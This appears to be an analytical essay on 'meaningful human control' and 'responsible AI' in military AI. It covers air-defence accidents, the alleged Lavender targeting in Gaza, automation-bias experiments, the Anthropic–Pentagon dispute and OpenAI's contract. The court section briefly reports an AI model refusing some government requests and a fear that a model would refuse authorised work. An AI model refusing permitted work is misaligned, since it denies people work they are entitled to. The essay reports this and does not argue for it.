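Armies and navies have let machines select targets in air defence for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines how this has changed the human operators' role. It catalogues 28 systems and analyses well-known failures, including the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020, which killed all 176 people on board. In a summary with the same title, Bode (2021) argues that these systems have gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force and set a bad precedent for what counts as meaningful control.

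The University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* restates the claim that, under some conditions, human control over specific decisions has already become "essentially meaningless". Operators don't sufficiently understand how the weapon reaches its decisions or what is happening around it, and they lack time to think. Their roles are "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex", because the machine does nearly everything but they still have to notice the rare moment when it is wrong.

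In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and rely on the system.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, largely accepted this diagnosis. In 2005 it recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Iran's investigators blamed the 2020 disaster on human error, saying that the operator had used a misaligned radar and fired without permission. Both bodies treated the operator as the last safeguard, but only the American board said what an operator would need in order to do that job.

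The board's recommendations are the kind of change the test is meant to find, but they were prompted by a friendly-fire accident and came eight years before Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control".

If crews often can't question the machine's output, weapons already in service are a poor model for a standard of control, which counts against Horowitz and Scharre's method. Crootof's warning about delay is a good reason to let a ship's gun fire automatically, but it doesn't justify describing the sailor beside it as in meaningful control.

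### Twenty seconds in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI-based program called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), their report relied on several sources in Israeli intelligence.

Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) summarises the journalist Yuval Abraham's main allegations. The Lavender program had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why a name was listed or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they would personally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

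That check catches an error only if the program has marked a woman. It cannot show whether a man on the list is a fighter, a fighter's brother or a neighbour who now uses the fighter's old phone.

The time spent on each name also matters because the list is long. Reviewing a hypothetical list of 30,000 names at twenty seconds each would take about 167 hours, or one working week for five officers. At ten minutes each, it would take 5,000 hours. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

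The army rejected this description. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Conversation reports that the army also said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law.

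The army's second reply and the allegation could both be true, because the reply describes what analysts must do and the allegation is about what they did. An officer who spends twenty seconds on a name may be breaking the rule, or the rule may be loose enough to allow it. Calling Lavender a database doesn't disprove the allegation either, because officers can treat a database as a list of targets. Opinio Juris observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

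RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. It still finds that the evidence suggests a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. The accounts from several insiders deserve weight, but the twenty-second figure describes one person's practice, not an average for the whole army.

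There is no public evidence that "meaningful human control" or "responsible AI" stopped a strike in Gaza or gave an analyst more time. Lavender is decision-support software, so rules on autonomous weapons would not cover it. In its defence, the army cited the duty to verify targets under international humanitarian law.

### "Humans make final calls"

The American military has given a similar assurance about its 2026 conflict with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using AI and said that humans make the final decisions.

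The confirmation does not establish the more serious claim that AI proposed the targets. "Advanced AI tools" could mean software that ranks buildings to bomb, translates intercepted calls or schedules refuelling aircraft. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's uses of Claude, the AI model made by his company, Anthropic. Either may or may not involve choosing targets.

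If AI did propose targets, the assurance that a human was in the loop is little evidence of the quality of the review. The software may also have shaped the officer's choice. If it selects 50 buildings from 10,000, the officer may never see the evidence that would have made one of the 50 look ordinary.

The share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected would be a useful figure, but it would need context. If reviewers rejected none, the software might be excellent, or nobody might really be checking it.

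### How often do people overrule a machine?

Experiments on automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, give some idea of what a person's approval is worth.

In 2024 Michael Horowitz, who had earlier written about human control with Scharre, and Lauren Kahn published an experiment that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or to a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

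This suggests that a short course on AI could make an officer more credulous, but the evidence is indirect. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their existing knowledge instead of training them.

Another 2024 study, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, more closely simulated a decision to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images and judged whether one of them showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases. About 70 per cent of their first answers were correct, but this fell to around half after the robot disagreed.

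Random advice is a harsh test, because following it does harm on average. If a program is more accurate than its reviewer, a reviewer who defers to it will make fewer mistakes than one who keeps overruling it. So automation bias is most dangerous when the software is unreliable or when the army uses it in conditions it wasn't tested for.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in AI and had been warned about its mistakes. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half had access only to correct suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent.

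Some of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice, since no group worked without advice. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the training helped. But it suggests that training alone doesn't make wrong advice harmless, even when people are free to ignore it. Both the American declaration and the A Coruña text rely heavily on training.

None of these experiments tested officers approving real strikes. Officers may be more careful than the participants because lives are at stake, or less careful because they are tired and under pressure. But the experiments show why a human's approval of each strike is weak evidence that the human affected the decision.

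The imaginary tool for finding rocket launchers marked 194 vehicles, of which 99 were not launchers. Without a review, the army might attack all 99. A reviewer who rejects seven in ten of the wrong marks would let about 30 through, and one who rejects half would let about 50 through. With either reviewer, the army could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike. An army could find out how good its reviewer is by planting known errors in the list during exercises, as the doctors' trial did, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

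### A supplier refuses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a clear case of a company refusing to allow some uses of its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

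These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The paragraph on "responsible AI" in Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 then made similar language standard for every AI contract.

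Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, its chief executive said that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

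The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. According to the District Court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

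Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and it was formally designated a "supply chain risk" in early March.

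Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that operations become uncertain if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable, because a commander should not have to seek a software company's approval during an attack.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". As the basis for this, he later cited a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations. Such calls would have been clumsy, but they were a way to loosen an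 existing limit. Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's two limits concerned broad areas of use.

The limit passes part of the test, since Anthropic denied the Pentagon a permission it wanted. It is much harder to show that any weapon changed. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The dispute arose from the words "lethal autonomous warfare" in the company's terms of use. Neither "meaningful human control" nor any text from Geneva gave Anthropic a right to refuse.

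Hegseth's memorandum required suppliers, under the heading of "responsible AI," to give up their own limits. The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier, so the term justified the policy more than it caused it.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of its red lines.

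The contract language it published is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

How much the clause prohibits therefore depends on when other rules require human control. The American delegation had denied at the UN talks that international law requires it, and Directive 3000.09 uses the word "judgment" instead. OpenAI could argue that the directive's safeguards amount to requiring human control, but the Pentagon could answer that it chose "judgment" deliberately. On the Pentagon's reading, the clause might prohibit very little.

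OpenAI says it does not rely on the clause alone. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signals, but less of one for a weapon with a working data link, which could in principle receive its targets from a distant server.

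These technical measures could still be stronger than Anthropic's limits, which were only contractual. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, whereas Anthropic had no way to do this. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how well the measures work.

OpenAI says that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this appears incorrect. The question became more pressing in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. If Howard and Versweyveld are right, the Pentagon can weaken the clause by changing its own policy.

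The wording on surveillance became firmer after the agreement was announced. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition also covers personal data bought from companies. OpenAI announced no similar change to the clause on weapons.

Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons would address the problem alleged in Gaza, because officers there formally approved the targets. OpenAI's contract also bars its system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but a twenty-second approval would seem to satisfy that wording.

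### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In March a California court temporarily blocked the measures challenged there, calling the supply-chain risk designation "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reported. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the parallel designation under the other law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

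On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as a danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

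The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the law before it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company may have had noble intentions, and said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. But it held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised.

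The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not alter a model once the Pentagon had it. The Washington majority noted the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both statements can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and may discover such refusals then.

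Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider its case on 13 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

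The rulings were about retaliation, procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk", and did not settle how much human control a weapon needs. Even Lin's ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government but not a right to keep a contract on its own terms.

### What is documented and what is alleged

| Case | Documented | Alleged or disputed | What the people in control had |
|---|---|---|---|
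| Air defence | Fatal errors with operators at the controls, and an American recommendation to give them more control | Whether control is "essentially meaningless" beyond the conditions Bode and Watts describe | In the Patriot accident, about a minute and training to trust the system |
| Gaza | The army uses Lavender to cross-reference intelligence on suspected fighters | Approvals lasting about twenty seconds, with little checking of the evidence | By one source's account, time to check the target's sex, while the army says analysts examine each target independently |
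| Iran | The American military used "advanced AI tools" | Whether the tools proposed targets, and how closely people reviewed them | The final decision, according to the military |
| Anthropic | The refusal, the Pentagon's penalties and two conflicting rulings | Whether the limits endangered operations, and how much OpenAI's clause prohibits | Months to negotiate, no direct view of how the military used Claude, and the power to refuse at a high price |

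The phrase "human control" could apply to the people in every row of the table, although some had months and others had seconds. The public record has the least information about the power to refuse. It doesn't show what happened to an Israeli analyst who rejected a name or an American officer who questioned a target. The only refusal documented in detail came from a company, which says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

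## Why has no definition been agreed?

Article 36 asked the British government in 2013 to "elaborate" meaningful human control, and states still have no common definition of it. They haven't agreed on a definition of "responsible AI" either, although dozens of governments have endorsed texts under that name. The cause may be the ideas themselves, the interests of those who use the terms, or the rules under which states negotiate.

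If people define the terms differently because they weigh values differently, scholars with no weapons to protect should disagree much as governments do, and states should fail to agree on concrete measures as well as on wording. If states' interests are the cause, a state's position should follow from the weapons it builds, and disinterested scholars should agree on a definition. If the CCW's consensus rule is the cause, agreed definitions should appear wherever that rule does not apply.

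### Describing and approving at the same time

People use "meaningful human control" and "responsible" both to describe something and to approve of it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick". Bravery is another example, since someone who calls a firefighter brave is describing what she did, such as going into a burning house, and also approving of it. Similarly, someone who says a weapon is under meaningful human control is describing an arrangement between people and the weapon and also judging it good enough. "Responsible" is used in the same way for software and the people behind it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether the term applies.

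Testing weapons cannot settle some disagreements about meaningful human control, because people want that control for different reasons. Suppose trials show that a munition that chooses among enemy radars on its own kills two bystanders in every hundred attacks, while a version that waits for a person's approval kills five, because the delay gives the radar crews time to drive into a village. Someone who mainly wants to spare bystanders may find enough human control in the careful design and launch of the first version, while someone who thinks a machine must never choose whom to kill will accept only the second.

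In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) argued that some disputes of this kind never end but are still perfectly reasonable. He imagined a game like skittles with no points or judges. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best, but some prize speed and others direction or spin. No general rule can settle the disagreement. The argument still has a point, because a fine performance can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change sides.

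Gallie gave five conditions that define an essentially contested concept and two more that justify continuing to use it. The table applies all seven to both terms.

| Gallie's condition | "Meaningful human control" | "Responsible AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Met, since no government boasts of lacking it | Met, since the label is plainly praise |
| 2. The achievement has several parts | Met: knowledge, time, limits and the power to stop an attack | Met: testing, records, lawful use and someone who answers for the result |
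| 3. People can rank the parts differently | Met: Human Rights Watch stresses the time of attack, Britain the weapon's whole life | Met: the Pentagon stressed careful development in 2022 and lawfulness in 2026 |
| 4. New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Met: a sensor that reliably recognised surrender would change the argument | Met: AI that writes military software led to new rules in 2026 |
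| 5. Each side knows that others use the term differently and defends its own use against theirs | Partly met | Met in the Pentagon's case, less clearly elsewhere |
| 6. All sides accept the authority of one original example | Doubtful | More doubtful still |
| 7. Competition between the uses plausibly improves the achievement | Some sign of it | Little sign of it |

Human control only partly meets the fifth condition, because Gallie assumes that every party wants to claim the contested term. By 2021 the United States hoped to replace "human control" with "responsible governance", according to Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, and Russia complained that "meaningful human control" merely politicised the talks. Both were trying to get rid of the phrase rather than claim it for themselves. "Responsible AI" fits the condition better. When Hegseth "clarified"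 it against "utopian idealism", he kept the label and attacked other people's use of it.

### Is there a shared example?

Gallie required an original example, which he called an exemplar, because without one the teams might be playing different games. If one team were trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they would have nothing to argue about once somebody pointed this out. He called a concept whose users differ in this way "radically confused". *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes the exemplar as "a common ancestor each claims to represent truly".

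Article 36 used "meaningful human control" to name something it feared people would lose, and asked states to supply the details. It did not derive the phrase from a weapon that everyone agreed was under proper control. Weapons already in service are the obvious examples, but writers disagree about whether they show proper control. Horowitz and Scharre use them as a benchmark, while Bode and Watts treat air-defence crews as a warning.

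Gallie applied this condition fairly loosely in his own examples. He admitted that art has several independent traditions. For democracy, he accepted a long, vague tradition of revolts and reforms, and noted that many different movements claim to draw on the French Revolution. By that standard, the law of war might supply an exemplar for human control in the commander who judges an attack before ordering it and answers for it afterwards. Austria, the United States and the ICRC could all accept that exemplar but would still disagree about whether a commander who launches a two-hour search over 400 square kilometres fits it.

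It is hard to find even a rough example of "responsible AI" that all sides accept. The Pentagon's 2020 principles influenced other texts, but China has no reason to accept their authority, and the Pentagon's own leadership has rejected one of the principles. No military AI system seems to serve as an agreed example either.

Much of the dispute about "responsible" is probably confusion in Gallie's sense, where people use one word for different things. The word can refer to careful development, dependable software, lawful use or having a person who answers for the outcome, and an army could want all four. Separate names would clear up much of this dispute. Some of the dispute about "control" is also confusion, since Australia and South Africa use the word for different activities, but separate names would not settle how much say a person must have in a decision to kill.

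Marossi (2021) cautions that Gallie meant his theory for a few political concepts, such as democracy and justice, where people who disagree about the meaning also disagree about whole systems of values. The dispute over whether machines may choose whom to kill is of that kind, but disputes over whether an engineer's records are good enough to count as "traceable" usually are not.

Rivalry has arguably improved ideas about human control, as Gallie's seventh condition requires. Critics of a simple "human in the loop" rule led others to consider search areas, time limits and what an operator knows. However, Gallie warned that competition can do more harm than good, and admitted that his own example, sport, was unusually harmless. In this case, armies are using weapons with autonomous functions while the argument continues.

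### Who gains from which wording?

A state that builds autonomous weapons benefits from wording that it can use against a rival's weapons without limiting its own. Two statements from 2018 would have that effect. Israel told the GGE that "humans are always those who decide", which would put every weapon under human control by definition. China described the weapons at issue as machines that evolve by themselves and allow no human intervention. Few armies would want such a machine, so a ban on it would barely restrict China.

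Campaigners gain from a phrase that attracts many supporters, and a detailed definition would drive some of them away. Roff's article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives this some support. She writes that after 2013 the campaign group Article 36 said little about what "meaningful human control" required in military doctrine, training or procedure, and she links this to the group's aim of getting states to join discussions. But the group had listed its main requirements from the start, and in 2025 it asked states to write specific obligations, so any tactical vagueness was only partial.

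Governments' positions at the November 2026 review conference only partly match their interests. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, all developers of AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, and Ukraine depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia.

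Interests could explain these exceptions. Ukraine may hope that a treaty would restrain Russia, and China may expect its narrow definition to prevail. But if interests can explain both support and opposition after the fact, states' positions do little to test that explanation.

A government may accept a standard as its own policy but reject it as an international rule. Reliability and traceability are Pentagon principles, yet Human Rights Watch partly blames the United States for weakening the September 2026 text, from which both words were removed. If the United States did oppose the words, it can hardly have found them meaningless, since it uses them in its own policy. It more likely objected to letting other states invoke them against American weapons. This need not be cynical, since a government can think a standard sensible and still not trust its rivals to interpret it.

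The proposed timetable also suggests this. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that the United States proposed spending five years on agreeing a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this, saying that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. A government that mainly wanted clearer terms would have less reason to spend that long on a mandate.

National interest explains less about the American position on "responsible AI". The United States co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against the second in 2025 under a new president, although its need for weapons had not changed much.

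### Wording that nobody rejects

When decisions require consensus, it is safer for a delegate to propose a loose phrase than a precise definition, which gives every other delegation something to object to. If talks over one phrase stall, the easiest remedy is to try another.

By 2018 the GGE had many alternative terms for human control. Kakko reproduces a table from its report that year listing four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns. Taking one of each gives 192 possible phrases, including "ensuring meaningful human control", "maintaining sufficient human supervision" and "exerting appropriate human judgment". Kakko thinks the various terms meant essentially the same thing. If so, the delegates had spent their time looking for wording that others would accept.

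The same thing happened in November 2026, when "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" in the GGE's mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) attributes the change to Russia and quotes the fuller wording, "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The words "by consensus" preserve every state's veto for the next two years. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the final days a "masterclass" in how consensus can dilute broad support for new law.

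But the consensus rule prevents agreement only when a state chooses to block it. The CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, and their protocol on unexploded remnants of war took effect in 2006. (Antena 3 repeats a claim that the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years, which overlooks that protocol.) Russia and the United States had the same veto, but diplomats told The Guardian in November that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

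States have also left key terms undefined where they did not need consensus. The Pentagon could have defined "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its 2023 directive without any other government's agreement, but it did not. The REAIM summits allow reluctant states to stay out, so the willing ones could have set a strict standard for "responsible" AI. They did not, perhaps because broad language makes it easier to attract many signatures.

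### What scholars and lists of measures show

Scholars have not agreed on a definition either, which suggests that interests are not the only cause. Writers who have tried to specify human control would judge the same radar attack differently, and new accounts keep appearing. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophical paper, tries to fill gaps in accountability with collective responsibility. It would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop but might accept some with a human on the loop, under restrictive conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow weapons with a human on the loop only for defence.

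This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scholars also have interests. Proposing a new account does more for their reputations than agreeing with an old one. Some have also worked with the parties to the dispute. Roff and Moyes had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which wants a treaty. Canada's defence department supported a later paper by Roff, and she went on to work on the Pentagon's AI principles. Roff, who has seen the matter from several sides, maintains that "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" are "essentially saying the same thing". If she is right, the conceptual gap between the main opponents is small.

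States have also agreed on concrete measures more easily than a purely conceptual explanation would suggest. In their submissions for a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General, which Zamani summarises for the Lieber Institute, states said that people must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise the judgment IHL requires. People must also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, restrict the duration, area and scale of its use, and change its mission or switch it off. States with opposite views of the word "control" helped shape the rolling text of December 2025, which includes most of these points in some form.

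States agree on general commitments but not on the value judgments needed to apply them. They can promise to exercise the judgment that IHL demands, but they dispute what IHL demands. They can also promise that people will be able to limit a weapon's search for targets without settling whether ten minutes or ten hours is too long. A longer search might find more enemy radars but also expose more villagers to mistakes, and technical expertise cannot determine how to weigh radars against villagers' lives.

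Conflicting values best explain the disagreement over how much human control is enough. They explain much less about why some governments refuse to make familiar safeguards binding, a decision that depends more on those governments' interests. The consensus rule then lets one unwilling government hold back all the others. "Responsible AI" lacks an agreed definition more because of confusion, and because governments find it useful to have a flattering label that each can define for itself.

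### Would a fixed definition be a mistake?

Some people think states are right not to settle on a definition. In its submission for the 2024 report, the United States wrote that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", and that computers may perform some functions better than people. Zamani adds that autonomous systems differ too much for one list to fit them all. A munition may be impossible to recall, so an off switch does little, but a person launches it, so it is relatively easy to say who is accountable. Software that plans whole operations may leave a much longer gap between a human decision and the final strike, and an off switch might matter a great deal there.

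Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also object to a uniform rule, but they take a stricter position and propose different levels of control for different weapons. They find the Dutch approach too loose because it leaves a weapon free of human restraint after launch, which is especially troubling among civilians. They think the variety of weapons is a reason to write several rules rather than leave the matter open.

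Law often deals with variety by setting a minimum standard. Many countries set a maximum blood alcohol level for drivers and separately forbid dangerous driving, so a sober driver who speeds past a school still breaks the law. Legislators did not have to define good driving first. States could likewise require every order to launch an autonomous weapon to specify a maximum search time, a maximum search area and the permitted targets, without agreeing on one set of figures for all weapons. Investigators could then check whether the order contained these limits and whether the weapon stayed within them.

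A careless commander could still specify an area as large as a province and a period as long as a week. To prevent that, states would have to agree on some maximum, at least for towns, and the dispute about values would return on a smaller scale. Armies might also treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of them. Changes in technology are a lesser problem, because the CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years and could revise the figures there, though only by consensus.

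## Does a shared vocabulary reduce disagreement or hide it?

People can use a phrase to get something done before they agree on what it means. On 10 April 1998 the parties to Northern Ireland's peace talks promised to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists thought this meant that the political party Sinn Féin could not sit in government until its armed ally, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), gave up its weapons. Sinn Féin thought it had only promised to try. A clearer sentence would probably have lost the support of one side.

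The two readings came into conflict as soon as a government was formed. Britain suspended that government in February 2000, after ten weeks, and the IRA did not finish disarming until September 2005. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording they leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. In Northern Ireland it helped secure a settlement under which far fewer people were killed, but it also postponed a dispute that then took years to resolve.

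### What people can do without agreeing

The legal scholar Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that the law depends on partial agreement. People settle on an outcome and a fairly narrow reason for it without agreeing on deeper principles. Two judges might both allow a protest march, one because she prizes free speech and the other because he distrusts the police, and sign a ruling that mentions neither view. Sunstein says that when people cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He considers such agreements an important source of social stability.

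States did something like this with the measures in the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025. Austria can support a way of switching a weapon off because it believes humans must always remain in control, and the United States can support the same measure because it helps commanders obey existing law. Neither has to accept the other's reason. By contrast, many states accept "meaningful human control" in the abstract but disagree about the particulars. Sunstein's argument therefore favours the list of measures over the phrase.

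Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) offers a better defence of the phrase. It examines the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, founded in 1908. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment shapes evolution. He needed help from amateur collectors, hired field hands, university administrators and wealthy patrons, most of whom had other goals.

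Star and Griesemer explain this cooperation partly by "boundary objects", things that several groups recognise as the same but use for their own purposes, such as a species of bird or the terrain of California. An amateur might prize a rare bird for its own sake, while Grinnell wanted to know how its habitat had affected it. Such objects are "weakly structured in common use" and take on a stricter meaning within each group.

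"Meaningful human control" fits that description well. Diplomats in Geneva use the term loosely, and it takes on a stricter meaning when campaigners draft a treaty or a scholar sets out conditions for a commander. But Star and Griesemer also attribute the museum's success to Grinnell's exact procedures for collecting and describing specimens. Collectors did not have to care about evolution as long as they followed those procedures.

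Armies have no common procedure like Grinnell's for autonomous weapons, so nobody could compare their records. They would come closer to having one if every launch order had to state its limits in the same form.

The Geneva talks provide some evidence that working on shared wording brings governments together. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026.

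This evidence has two weaknesses. The later count comes from a campaign that was lobbying for a treaty throughout, so the text may not explain the change. The figures also leave out states that opposed binding rules despite taking part in the work on the text, such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

### Agreeing on a sentence and nothing else

Two naval officers might both say that people must keep control of their weapons, when one means that a captain chooses where a munition searches and the other that the captain can call it back. They will not notice the difference until somebody launches a munition that cannot be recalled.

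The Geneva texts show how easily shared wording can support different readings. The rolling text did not call for "meaningful" control, yet Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered that March, urged states to keep all the elements in it "that relate to ensuring meaningful human control". Six months later, Turkey joined the consensus on a text derived from it, after declaring that the wording on control created no new legal standard.

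Using the same words for different positions does no harm as long as everyone knows it is happening. Turkey was open about how it read the text, and Stop Killer Robots asked for a treaty with clearer rules, so neither thought the text had settled the matter. The danger is greater for people who did not take part in the negotiations. A member of parliament who hears that all the CCW's parties have accepted "control and human judgment" could reasonably conclude that the problem is solved and turn to something else.

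In his analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the September description of autonomous weapons "a mixed success" and expects the questions it leaves unresolved to resurface in any future negotiations. If they do, negotiators will have to spend time on them again while armies go on buying weapons. After the review conference, Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

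Kakko warns that a deadlock over terms can stall negotiations, especially if some governments think that others care more about the regulation than about the words. Kakko proposes that states accept "meaningful human control" in at least a rudimentary form, stop challenging it and discuss the rules. This would save time only if the objection is to the wording itself.

### Banning the word

One way to find out is to separate the meanings of a shared term and see whether people still disagree. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A man walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them and they always face each other. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it,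 then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

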